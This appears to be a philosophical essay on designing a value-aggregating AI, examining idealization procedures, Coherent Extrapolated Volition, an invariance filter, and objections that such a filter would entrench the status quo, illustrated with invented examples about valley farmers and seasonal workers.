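A subjectivist might reply that idealizing is justified simply because it gives better answers. Enoch finds this ad hoc, since one could build many theories to fit the answers one wants. The philosopher David Lewis suggested another defence, which appeals to ordinary practice. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch answers that this practice makes sense only because people tacitly believe in independent values and are trying to detect them. But he concedes that his argument doesn't apply to philosophers who think this ordinary belief is confused and want to replace it with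 something better. Sobel points out that many leading subjectivists present their views as such a replacement.

Sobel's own reason also draws on how you would find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. You might have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case her toothpaste spoils the first one. You can tell that these steps improve the test without knowing which flavour she will prefer. They give her a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like, which is a fact, but not one about what is good.

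In Sobel's view, a desire that rests on a false picture is not really a desire for the thing itself. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she could not have with him. Improved desires also need not be alien to the actual person. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse because the answer might give them new desires.

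This gives the designers a reason to exclude "no change" that doesn't depend on whether they like its results. Most of the farmers have never thought about what it would be like for the workers to vote, so their present opposition hardly counts as a judgment about that option.

But Sobel's argument covers less than the filter requires. He defends an account of what is good for a person, and although he thinks the argument extends to reasons for action, he admits that subjectivism is more contentious beyond matters of taste. Whether the seasonal workers should vote is not a matter of taste. His argument also supports information and vivid acquaintance much better than it supports coherence or the removal of self-interest. If information were the only admissible procedure, four of the farmers would still want the upstream farms to take all the water, and that allocation would pass the filter.

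Even a perfect understanding of one's options may be impossible. Sobel's objection to theories of this kind is that nobody could compare all her possible first kisses, because after several she could no longer experience one as a person who had never been kissed. Enoch renewed his attack on the subjectivists in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

The designers don't have to wait for this debate to end. If they believe in independent moral facts, they can exclude "no change" because idealizing attitudes is meant to make them track those facts more accurately, just as repairing a watch makes it track the time more accurately. If they don't, Sobel gives them a reason to exclude it at least wherever people misunderstand the question. Someone who thinks raw attitudes are already the correct standard could object to both arguments, but he would have no use for a filter that idealizes people.

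Consent may be a separate reason to ask for present support, because people should have a say before a machine rearranges their lives, even if everyone's present opinion is mistaken. Designers who accept this reason should add an explicit consent rule with its own threshold, so that everyone can see what it blocks. If they build the requirement into the choice of procedures instead, they will present a political safeguard as a finding about people's improved values.

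### Three places to look for a standard

Excluding "no change" doesn't settle which procedures to include. The designers could look for a standard that is independent of people's attitudes, or they could base the standard on the attitudes people have now or on those they would have after idealization.

Full information is the most promising candidate outside people's attitudes. It corrects simple mistakes about means, like Fred's guess about the box, and someone who knew everything would have no further facts to wait for. But no human brain could hold every fact, so a fully informed Mara would have to be a very different creature. Similarly, giving an ant full information would require replacing almost everything about it, and few people would treat the result as an authority on what ants want.

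Facts also leave many choices open. The designers have to decide whether a person judges better when she is calm or when she is indignant, which influences count as bias, and how to balance simple principles against strong intuitions. Standards borrowed from science, where people can check which methods work, may not apply here. Even if simple theories tend to be true in physics, it doesn't follow that simple principles are better in ethics. In practice, the designers will settle these matters using their own values. If they think pity for hill people is sentimental, they will probably list it among the biases to remove, and so a few people's present opinions can shape everyone's idealized verdicts.

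The designers could avoid imposing their own standard by letting each person choose how to be improved. This fits the idea that a person's good depends on her own attitudes. CEV is similar, since it depends on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But people can be as confused about how to reflect as they are about everything else. Suppose a woman enjoys seeing a colleague fail but wishes she didn't. Both are attitudes she has now, so we need a reason to say that the wish represents her better self and to use it to judge the enjoyment.

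This method also shields her views about reflection from criticism, because they are used to choose the procedure but are not themselves examined under any procedure. Some people would choose to settle their beliefs early and never hear anything that might disturb them. Present opinion therefore affects the result more directly under this method than under either of the others. Suppose two of the five farmers say that an honest man sticks to what he was taught, and choose to be left alone. If both oppose votes for the workers, at most three farmers can accept the conclusion, and it fails. In general, people who reject a conclusion now and refuse all improvement can block it if there are more than n − k of them. With a threshold of 80 per cent, that means just over a fifth of the population.

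The damage is smaller if everyone chooses a procedure that could change their mind, as when all five farmers agree to hear the arguments.

The last option is to use the procedure that people would choose after idealization. This could correct for the farmers' stubbornness, since they might want to hear the arguments if they were wiser. But we would first have to choose a way of making them wiser, and choosing it by what they would want if they were wiser is circular.

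Accepting any procedure that people endorse after going through it could avoid the circularity, but this test is far too easy to pass. A cult that changes its members' values will usually also teach them that they saw the truth when they joined. Even a procedure that leaves opinions unchanged can pass, since anyone who is content with her present opinions will also be content with it.

A gentler version proceeds in small steps. Mara approves one modest improvement, then the slightly wiser Mara approves the next, and so on. This is a reasonable way to begin, since it at least avoids handing everything over to a stranger at once. But Mara can still veto the first step based on her present opinions, and a long series of acceptable steps could end somewhere that none of the earlier Maras would have accepted. Someone would then have to judge whether her values had improved or merely drifted.

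### Letting people choose their ideal selves

One proposal for Greenie, the environmentalist with several equally well-informed ideal selves, was to let the actual Greenie decide which of them to trust. The chosen self would act like a trustee rather than simply carry out her present wishes, because it would know things she doesn't and would have resolved her contradictions.

Greenie can make the final choice, even though idealization was meant to correct her ignorance and muddled thinking, because it has already removed every option that depends on false beliefs or bad reasoning. None of the remaining options is more rational than another. She need not choose the most familiar one. She might look at the eco-terrorist and realize, with some excitement, that this was the life she had been missing. People do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because they don't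 want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it.

Present attitudes have only a limited effect under this rule. If all of Greenie's ideal selves reject an opinion, she can't bring it back by choosing among them. But where they disagree, she chooses by her present taste, and the results for a group can be drastic.

Suppose each farmer in the valley may choose one of three ideal selves: one with more information, one who has heard the arguments, and one without self-interest. The four upstream farmers can all choose the informed self, who still wants the water. Their conclusion then passes with four supporters, although it failed badly after argument and after the removal of self-interest. Giving the workers votes could fail in the same way. One farmer would still oppose it with more information, and one would still oppose it without self-interest. If these are two different farmers,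 each can choose the self who opposes it, and support falls to three. The farmers would then have restored both of their original opinions, even though no minimal procedure was available to them.

### Striking out procedures whose results shock us

Designers could also choose the procedures by looking at what each one recommends. We can call it rejection by result when they reject a procedure only because its recommendation shocks them.

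Under the invariance filter, removing a procedure can only lengthen the list of approved conclusions. It can therefore save a present opinion that the procedure would have overturned, but it can never block a conclusion. The upstream farmers, alarmed about their water, might strike out argument and the removal of self-interest. Only information would remain, and their conclusion would pass with four supporters. The workers' votes would pass too, and so would the founding family's ownership of the river, which four farmers accept when they know its history. To block these two conclusions, the farmers would have to replace information with "no change", and the machine would then approve exactly what four of them think today.

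Rejecting procedures for their results also makes agreement among the rest worthless as evidence. Suppose eight procedures each gave a yes or a no at random. The chance that all eight would support a particular opinion is 1 in 256, so we would be impressed if they did. But if the designers reject every procedure that gives a no, the remaining ones will always agree, provided at least one is left.

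The ancient Greeks in Arbital's example could take the lack of glorious deaths in battle as proof that their machine was broken. They might then keep adjusting the procedure until the glorious deaths returned. Each adjustment would feel like a repair, but the finished machine would return the opinion they started with.

There is still reason to look at the results, since the machine might really be broken. According to the Arbital article, if a calculation found no coherent sense in which people want to avoid being turned into paperclips, that would be grounds to suspect that someone had chosen a silly way of extrapolating. That seems right, but a Greek could raise the same suspicion about a calculation that found no wish for glory.

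Inspecting results can still be useful if a shocking result is treated as a reason to search for a fault, and the fault can be described without mentioning the result. For example, the machine may have used false records or left out half the arguments. Another warning sign is that the procedure could have persuaded people of anything, as a hypnotist might. This sign isn't reliable, though, because people come to love whichever town they grew up in, and few would call that brainwashing. A novel might also make generous readers selfish because of what it says, without containing a false statement, and those readers would judge differently before and after reading it whether it had corrupted them.

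Inspectors should also search just as hard for faults in procedures whose results they like. Sobel's ice cream test suggests a way to do this, because experts can run such tests double-blind, so that no one, including the designer, can steer the result towards a favourite flavour. Similarly, one group could examine how the procedures work without seeing the verdicts, while another could see the verdicts but have no power to change the procedures.

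Arbital's proposed check by the project's contributors includes two precautions of this kind. If the extrapolated people worry about the check, the machine deletes that worry, since otherwise the check could influence the result it is meant to examine. The extrapolated contributors must also judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, ignoring whether they might do better with a later attempt.

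Repeated repairs carry a further risk, even when the inspectors are honest. Arbital warns against taking a dozen tries at defining CEV, because the version that finally passed inspection would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. For the Greeks, that could be a machine whose forecasts include plenty of glorious deaths but which has a serious technical mistake that nobody noticed.

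### Agreement among procedures that share an assumption

Even if the designers avoid all these mistakes and every procedure still supports the same conclusion, how much we can learn from their agreement depends on what the procedures have in common. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about scientific models for decades.

Biologists' models of populations all contain simplifications that are strictly false. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) defended a way of learning from them anyway, with the slogan "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Bycroft (2010) explains in *Going Outside the Model* that this method, called robustness analysis, tests a model's result by checking whether different but related models give the same one.

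Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized this idea in 1993. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) sets out Orzack and Sober's argument. If we know that one of the models is true, a result they all share must also be true. But usually we know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true. The agreement may then reflect something the models have in common rather than anything about the world.

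The argument for the invariance filter assumes that the set of admissible procedures includes the true idealization. If every procedure in the set is flawed, their agreement doesn't guarantee anything.

In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins defended the method. According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, he thought it could show how far we can understand a system without knowing all its details. They also defend the method but are careful about what it tests. Their main example is the economist Paul Krugman's model of why manufacturing gathers in one region. In the model, firms cluster when large-scale production is much cheaper, firms have a lot of market power, and transport costs are low. To keep the mathematics simple, Krugman assumed that part of each shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg.

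Nobody believes that goods melt, so critics could suspect that this trick produced the result. Later economists replaced it with a more ordinary transport charge, changed how the model represents consumers' tastes, and reached the same main conclusion. This is good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on the melting goods. But all the models still assumed that transport costs something and that large-scale production is cheaper, so their agreement couldn't test these assumptions.

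Kuorikoski and colleagues conclude that agreement increases our confidence only if we already have some reason to believe the shared assumptions and no positive reason to think that when one of the varying assumptions misleads us, another will mislead us in the same way. The second condition failed in a case they mention from evolutionary biology. Several models seemed to show that natural selection could not act on whole groups, but the philosopher William Wimsatt argued that the models agreed because they all contained the same hidden bias towards explaining groups by their individual members.

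Idealization procedures can share a bias just as easily. Suppose three procedures inform people, expose them to arguments and remove their self-interest, and all three are carried out in a quiet room because the designers assume that people judge best when they are calm. Ines's fellow workers are furious about wages that the farmers kept from them years ago. In the quiet room, everyone's anger fades, and all three procedures support the conclusion that the farmers owe nothing. The anger may have clouded people's judgment, or it may have made them notice the injustice. We can't find out which by comparing procedures that all calm people down, however many we use.

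Suppose each of three procedures has a one-in-five chance of giving the wrong verdict. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 125. But if their only source of error is a shared assumption, they are all wrong whenever it is false, so the chance is one in five. Adding ten more procedures with the same assumption would make the agreement look much more impressive, but the chance that they are all wrong would still be one in five.

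### What a varied set would need

For each assumption that someone has good reason to suspect, the set of admissible procedures should include at least one that does not rely on it. If someone doubts that reflection should be calm, some people should reflect while they are indignant, perhaps after living with the workers for a season. If the designers worry that argument favours clever speakers, one procedure should rely on experience instead. Every procedure should also have changed some people's minds on similar questions, so that we know it can. People who disagree about the conclusions should choose the set together, before anyone has seen the verdicts.

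Fewer conclusions pass when a more varied set of procedures must all approve them, and a single bad procedure can block a conclusion that twenty good ones approve. Even good procedures sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a conclusion deserves to pass, and each of twenty procedures wrongly rejects it 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The filter would leave the other 64 per cent of such conclusions to the default, which may well be the existing arrangement.

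The designers could require support under only eighteen of the twenty procedures. The same conclusion would then pass about 92 per cent of the time. A single "no change" result could no longer block a conclusion, so votes for the workers could pass despite having only one supporter today. But the true idealization might be one of the two procedures that didn't support the conclusion, and ruling that out was the main reason for requiring support under every procedure.

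## How much of the conservatism objection rests on the confusion

Critics of the filter say that a machine built this way would preserve the moral opinions of its day. Their objection has three premises:

1. The filter acts only where all the admissible idealizations agree.
2. The idealizations agree only on what most people already accept.
3. Moral progress begins with views that most people reject.

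If all three are true, the machine never acts on a moral view while it is still new. The critics conclude that the filter blocks progress.

Premise 1 is a loose description of the rule, and premise 3 seems right given how few people once opposed slavery. The problem is premise 2, which mistakes agreement among idealized verdicts for agreement among people as they are. In the valley, voting rights for the seasonal workers passed the filter even though only one person in five currently supported them. Someone who believes premise 2 only because "agreement" sounds like something an opinion poll could measure has no argument left once the two meanings are distinguished.

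The conclusion also claims too much, because a machine that fails to act on a reform does not always block it. People won the vote and ended slavery without help from machines, and they could keep making reforms if a machine stayed out of the matter.

A careful critic can replace premise 2 with either of two more modest claims that don't depend on the confusion. The first is that idealized verdicts may stay so closely tied to present attitudes that good reforms fail even after idealization. The second is that the trouble may lie with practice rather than opinion, because existing arrangements continue where the filter approves nothing.

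### If reflection doesn't move people far enough

The critic can show that idealized verdicts stay too close to present ones even if some people change their minds, because a reform fails if even one admissible procedure leaves it short of the threshold. If the threshold is 80 per cent and 10 per cent of people accept the reform today, every admissible procedure has to raise acceptance by at least 70 points. The largest gain in a weekend among the Dallas results listed earlier was 27 points. Approval of interracial marriage rose by 90 points, but this took 63 years and happened for many reasons besides reflection.

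So the critic is probably right about filters that use short, mild procedures. Whether the critic is also right about long, demanding ones is an open empirical question, and the answer depends on the design. A minimal procedure can veto whatever is unpopular now, but designers can remove it once they notice it. Shared prejudices like the farmers' distrust of hill people can survive every procedure and are much harder to deal with.

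The critic also has to explain what makes the blocked reform good. If there are independent moral facts, a reform can be good even though no amount of reflection would lead people to it. A critic who thinks idealized attitudes determine what is good has to argue instead that the designers chose the wrong procedures, and that people would accept the reform under the right ones.

### What the machine does when nothing passes

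The claim about practice depends on the default. Suppose the filter approves no conclusion about keeping chimpanzees in cages for research. The designers might have chosen any of these defaults:

- The machine stays out. Mara's laboratory keeps its cages until people persuade the legislature, or the laboratory, to get rid of them.
- The machine enforces existing law. Activists who break in to film the cages now get caught every time.
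- The machine prevents any change in the law until the filter approves one.

If the machine prevents change, the objection succeeds completely, however well the machine idealizes people. If it enforces the law, reformers lose the methods that involve breaking the law, which have mattered a good deal in the past. If it stays out, they keep every method they had before, at least formally. But a machine that stays out of one question may still affect it by acting on others. The seasonal workers could once threaten to let the fruit rot. If the machine has since learned to pick fruit, the farmers can ignore a strike, even though the machine has taken no position on votes for the workers.

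Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to hold back rather than guess when people's wishes were too scattered or contradictory for it to make sense of. It would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. Where humanity's future depended on decisions people had not yet made, it was to keep the options open and wait.

### Easier to stop than to start

CEV's original rules seem likely to keep things as they are. They made agreement easier to block than to create, and they discounted distant recommendations faster than distant warnings. Yudkowsky wrote that the first procedure should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'"

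He gives no numbers, but the difference could become large. Suppose a recommendation loses half its force with each step away from people's present understanding, while a warning loses a tenth. After three steps, the recommendation keeps about 13 per cent of its force (0.5³) and the warning about 73 per cent (0.9³), so the warning counts nearly six times as much.

This doesn't always favour the status quo, because many reforms consist of stopping something. If our wiser selves would be horrified by the cages, that is a warning, and under the rules it would carry considerable weight even if people today found it baffling. A call to give the workers the vote is more like a recommendation, because somebody has to set up a new arrangement. The line between the two is blurry, since a reformer could describe the same change as "stop excluding the workers".

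Yudkowsky proposed that a decision should need more consensus the more of the future it rules out. Closing the cages would need fairly little, because it leaves most of the future open, while imposing one detailed constitution for ever would need a great deal. A machine following these rules could therefore abolish an old practice more easily than it could prescribe what should replace it.

Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the first procedure because of their "inertia". He thought of them as guesses that would be harder to remove once built in than to add later. They could still appear in the first procedure if they did not create "inertial mud" or demand unrealistic unanimity before people could adopt better rules.

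The invariance filter can also entrench existing rules. Suppose that under every admissible procedure, 70 per cent of people would lower the threshold from 80 per cent to 60. The proposal fails under the current threshold, even though it would pass under the one it proposes. The designers could make the threshold easier to change, but then 60 per cent of people could remove a protection that the other 40 per cent relied on.

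Yudkowsky's change of mind counts against the view that the conservatism objection rests entirely on confusion. He was worried about inertia among wishes the AI had already extrapolated, so he was not confusing them with present opinion.

### Unanimity in politics

Economists and political scientists have argued about the same problem in voting rules. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) compare two costs that a person faces when choosing a rule for her society. External costs are the harms that other people's decisions impose on her. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero when everyone must agree, because she can then veto anything that hurts her. Decision costs are the time and effort of bargaining, which rise as more people must agree.

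Suppose external costs are 40 under a bare majority, 15 under a four-fifths rule and 0 under unanimity, while decision costs are 10, 20 and 90. The totals are 50, 35 and 90, so she should choose the four-fifths rule. If decision costs were zero, she should choose unanimity.

In Buchanan and Tullock's account, external costs reach zero under a rule that lets any one person block a decision. They accept that a harm that continues because nobody can agree to stop it is also a cost, but they expect people to bargain it away. In their example, smoke from a factory dirties the houses nearby. If the smoke does £100 of damage and a cleaner chimney costs £60, the neighbours can pay the owner £80 to install one, and everybody gains. On their view, if no such payment could win everyone's agreement even when bargaining was free, the harm was only apparent.

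The invariance filter counts a yes or a no from each idealized person, with no payments between them. A high threshold therefore gives opponents much of the blocking power they would have under unanimity, without the bargaining that was supposed to make that power harmless. Arbital's version of CEV, in which extrapolated volitions bargain with one another, would restore some of that bargaining.

Payments also favour existing arrangements, because who pays whom depends on who holds the rights to begin with. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament granted slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. Requiring the owners' consent makes freeing enslaved people depend on a deal like this.

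The political scientist Rae (1975) rejected the ideal of deciding everything by consent, arguing that it is logically unattainable because people can't escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. In the valley, for example, three farmers want to stop the killing of animals for food and two want it to continue. If the farmers ban it, two of them live under a rule they reject. If they can't agree and do nothing, the killing goes on and the other three have to put up with it.

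In *The Orthodox Model of Majority Rule*, a later chapter, Buchanan and Tullock reply to the charge that requiring unanimity to change a constitution makes the status quo sacred. They point out that stable rules don't produce stable results. A town can keep the same laws for decades while its residents' incomes and jobs change completely. People also adopt new rules when everyone benefits, as voluntary organizations often do. Somebody who finds the rules intolerable can try to convert the others or, as a last resort, revolt. Buchanan and Tullock think she must always have the right to revolt, though the others then owe her no protection under the rules she has rejected.

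This is a fair defence of a filter whose machine does not intervene by default, because the filter can stay the same for a century while the society around it argues, votes and changes. The defence is weak where the existing rule is the injustice, as it was under slavery. The right to revolt is also of little use against a machine that can predict every revolt and has instructions to enforce the law.

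### Waiting before an irreversible step

The best reason for caution is that some mistakes can't be undone. Yudkowsky raised this point against a plan that seems safer, an AI that gives each individual her own wish. The programmers would have to decide how all these wishes interact, and nobody could change their decision later. He thought people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not back.

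An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. A reform has an 80 per cent chance of being right. It does 10 units of good a year for the next hundred years if it is right, and 10 units of harm a year if it is wrong. In ten years, people will find out whether it is right.

- If the machine acts now and can never undo the reform, the expected result is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000, or 600.
- If it waits ten years and then acts only if the reform is right, the result is 0.8 × 900, or 720.
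- If it acts now but can undo the reform after ten years, the result is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 100, or 780.

Waiting is better here than an irreversible reform but worse than a reversible one, and its value falls the longer it takes. If people needed twenty-five years to find out the truth, waiting would be worth the same as an immediate, irreversible reform. If they needed thirty, waiting would be worth only 560, and the machine should act at once even if it could never undo the reform.

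The defence also assumes that people learn something while they wait. If the default stops them from trying the reform anywhere, or from arguing about it freely, they may never find out whether it is right, and then waiting gains them nothing. Delay also does irreversible harm. The eighty units of expected good that the valley loses in the first ten years include the loss to workers who die without ever having voted.

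The argument from irreversible error supports caution about permanent changes more than it supports keeping things as they are. Where possible, it favors small trials that people can end. For example, one village could give its seasonal workers the vote for five years and study the results.

### Reversing the question

People often overvalue an arrangement because it already exists. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect this, using the example of a safe technology for raising human intelligence. The test is to ask someone who thinks more of something would be bad whether less of it would be good. If she rejects both, she is saying that the present amount is about right, and she should have a reason for thinking so. *Reversal test*, a page on the Alignment Forum, applies this to lifespan. Someone who objects to longer lives should either welcome shorter ones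 or explain why the current length is best.

The test works because very few of the possible amounts can be the best one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present amount were among them. Bostrom and Ord developed the test for debates about human enhancement but intended it for many other ethical and practical decisions. They also granted that people can often meet the challenge.

Suppose the farm at the bottom of the valley gets 10 per cent of the river's water. Neither an increase to 20 per cent nor a cut to 5 passes the filter, so the share stays at 10 by default. Anyone who infers that 10 per cent is the right share fails the reversal test, unless she has a further reason. For example, the farmers may have planted crops that suit the present division, so that any change would ruin a harvest.

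A defender of the filter can answer that the machine left the share at 10 per cent because it had no approved reason to change it, which doesn't imply that 10 per cent is right. On this view, the machine is conservative about acting, because it leaves existing opinions and practices alone until there is enough agreement to change them, but it is not conservative about values, which would mean treating those opinions or practices as correct.

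The answer is good, but it doesn't justify every default. If the same farmers, with the same idealized verdicts, had inherited a share of 20 per cent instead, again no change would pass the filter, and the bottom farm would keep twice as much water because of an accident of history. If the designers find that hard to defend, they can choose a default that gives the existing share no advantage, such as a fresh vote among the farmers each year.

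Conservatism about acting can also turn into conservatism about values over time. If Ines, the seasonal worker, asks the machine whether she should have a vote and it replies that it has not approved that conclusion, she may take this as a judgment against her. It would be more honest for the machine to add that it has not approved the opposite conclusion either, and to tell her whether the procedures give different results or the people disagree.

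### What ended slavery

Premise 3, that progress begins with views most people reject, is true of many reforms, but most unpopular views don't lead to progress. The heiress's claim to the whole river had as little support at first as giving the workers the vote. The filter is partly meant to block unpopular views, so the critic has to show that it blocks too many good ones.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on Britain's abolition of slavery suggests how this could happen. She argues that moral argument alone did little to persuade people who profited from slavery or took it for granted, because power over others distorts a person's moral judgment. Protest, including petitions, boycotts of slave-grown sugar and resistance by enslaved people, did much more. New experience also mattered, because emancipation tested defenders' confident predictions about what freed people would be like.

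If she is right, procedures that consist only of argument could miss abolition. If British people of 1780 had read every pamphlet for and against slavery, many might have found the replies in its defence convincing enough. A filter based on their verdicts would then have left abolition to the default, although their great-grandchildren thought slavery obviously wrong.

Adding a procedure that includes experience would not help, because a value must reach the threshold under every admissible procedure. Suppose that 30 per cent of people would accept abolition after argument alone, and 90 per cent after argument combined with years among free black neighbours. If the threshold is 80 per cent, abolition fails as long as argument alone remains an admissible procedure. The designers would have to replace it with the combined one, which they could defend by saying that somebody who has only read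 about slavery doesn't yet understand the question.

CEV leaves some room for social influence. Yudkowsky wanted the model to include other people, especially the social forces that make people nicer, rather than extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. But he thought such interactions were probably too complicated to predict in detail.

It is harder to say what a protest should look like inside an idealization procedure. A strike works partly because it costs the farmers money. If a simulated farmer changes his mind during a simulated strike, he may have finally listened to the workers, or he may just want his fruit picked. One test is to end the strike, restore his income and see whether he still agrees. Pressure that made him pay attention to a good reason should leave a lasting change, while pressure that merely frightened him may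 not. (It isn't a perfect test, because people also get used to things they once accepted out of fear.)

Anderson's account also makes the choice of default more important. When the procedures can't reproduce a real social movement, a machine that doesn't intervene at least allows one to happen, whereas a machine that enforced every existing law would have returned runaway slaves to their owners.

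### Twenty reforms

Some invented numbers show how one might divide the objection into the part that rests on the confusion and the part that doesn't. Take 20 reforms that are all good and all unpopular. A rule that acts only on present majority opinion blocks all 20. Suppose the invariance filter approves 12 of them and blocks 8, for these reasons:

| Why the filter blocks the reform | Number of reforms |
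|---|---|
| Nearly everyone starts with the same prejudice, and no procedure removes it | 3 |
| One procedure changes hardly any minds on this question | 2 |
| People still disagree after every procedure, so the default applies | 3 |

A critic who confused the two kinds of agreement would have expected the filter to block all 20. The confusion accounts for 12 of these, or 60 per cent of the objection, and the other 40 per cent still stands.

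To find such numbers, researchers would change one thing at a time. They would first remove the procedure that changes hardly any minds, and see that 2 more reforms pass. For the other 6, they would replace people's starting attitudes with those of a population that doesn't share the suspected prejudice. If 3 of these reforms now pass, the shared prejudice was to blame. The last 3 still divide people whatever the researchers do. (The weak procedure in this example is weak only on two questions. One that changed nobody's mind on anything would have blocked all 20.)

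The causes can overlap. A weak procedure and a shared prejudice might both block a reform, so that removing only one would leave it blocked. Whichever obstacle the researchers removed last would then seem to be the cause. They could avoid this by listing such reforms in a separate row.

Each kind of failure calls for a different response. The designers can drop the weak procedure and lose very little. Correcting the shared prejudices requires stronger procedures, perhaps ones that include more experience, and nobody knows how well those would work. Better procedures won't help with the 3 reforms on which people still disagree, where the damage depends on what the machine does by default. If it stays out, the reforms lose its powerful support but remain possible through ordinary politics, whereas they may be lost for good if it enforces the existing arrangement.

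Counting reforms also treats them all as equally important. Suppose abolition is one of the 20 and matters as much as 30 ordinary reforms, so that the whole list is worth 49 ordinary reforms. If abolition is among the 8 that the filter blocks, the filter blocks about three quarters of the list's value (37 of 49), even though it approves most of the reforms. The count also leaves out bad proposals. A filter that approves 12 good reforms and 5 terrible, unpopular proposals might be worse than one that approves nothing.

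No study has measured any of these shares. To do so, researchers would need a list of reforms that are good but still unpopular, and people would dispute every item on it. Past reforms are less controversial, but nobody can put their original opponents through the procedures now. A critic and a defender can use the arithmetic to find where they disagree, but not to settle who is right.

### The complaint that idealizing ignores people

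Other critics worry about the opposite, that idealization pays too little attention to people as they are. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues object that CEV gives an imagined, improved set of values "normative precedence" over the preferences people express. They trace this to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and no bias, would all reach the same values. On that assumption, disagreement is a mistake to be corrected.

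Leibo and colleagues think many disagreements come from different ways of life, and that more education or more time to think won't remove them. Trying to build one correct vision into a machine could then mean coercing everyone who doesn't fit it. They would rather strengthen the courts, legislatures and habits of compromise that let people live together without agreeing. They would also let communities adapt AI systems to their own norms within broader limits.

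Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues discuss a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's essay in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). Religious extremists who are about to finish a superintelligence ask what advice they would give an atheist in the same position, so that his errors wouldn't ruin the future. They then consider following that advice themselves. Leibo and colleagues take the story to mean that both sides discover a single extrapolated volition on which they agree.

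The charge of assuming convergence reads too much into Yudkowsky's essay. In his telling, the extremists favour extrapolating everyone partly because they expect everyone to end up accepting Islam. The two sides agree on the method but expect different results. Elsewhere in the essay he calls it "quite unlikely" that there is a grand unifying theory of morality that everyone would discover. The charge fits the invariance filter even less well, since the filter approves nothing on which idealized people remain divided.

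The complaint about precedence still applies, since the machine would overrule four of the five farmers on giving the workers the vote. Yudkowsky has a partial answer. He expected people's decisions to match their volitions once they became wiser, so that direct votes could settle things. Even before then, their immediate decisions were to count for something. But the farmers may reasonably ask who will judge when they are wise enough.

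The approach Leibo and colleagues prefer also has difficulty with moral progress. They acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that appropriate behaviour is not always morally good. An assistant that adapted perfectly to the norms of a slave-owning community would have helped run its plantations. They can reply that norms change through collective action and that AI systems should change with them. This reply leaves reform to people, much as a machine that stays out by default would.

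Both complaints can apply to the same filter. In the example of the 20 reforms, it overrides what most people want in 12 cases and blocks a good change in the other 8. Both can also apply to a single question. If the default is not to interfere with killing animals for food, the machine overrides the valley's majority and the old practice survives. Similarly, a filter based on opinions at the end of the Dallas weekend would have blocked the $15 minimum wage, which most participants had wanted when they arrived.

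The remedies conflict. If the designers require present consent as well as idealized agreement, the machine no longer overrides any majority, but all 12 approved reforms fail and the total blocked returns to 20. One compromise is to let the machine argue openly for an approved reform and act only once enough actual people agree. If it persuaded them in 7 of the 12 cases without manipulating them, it could carry out those 7 reforms with their consent. The other 5 would have to wait, although the same people would have supported them after more reflection.
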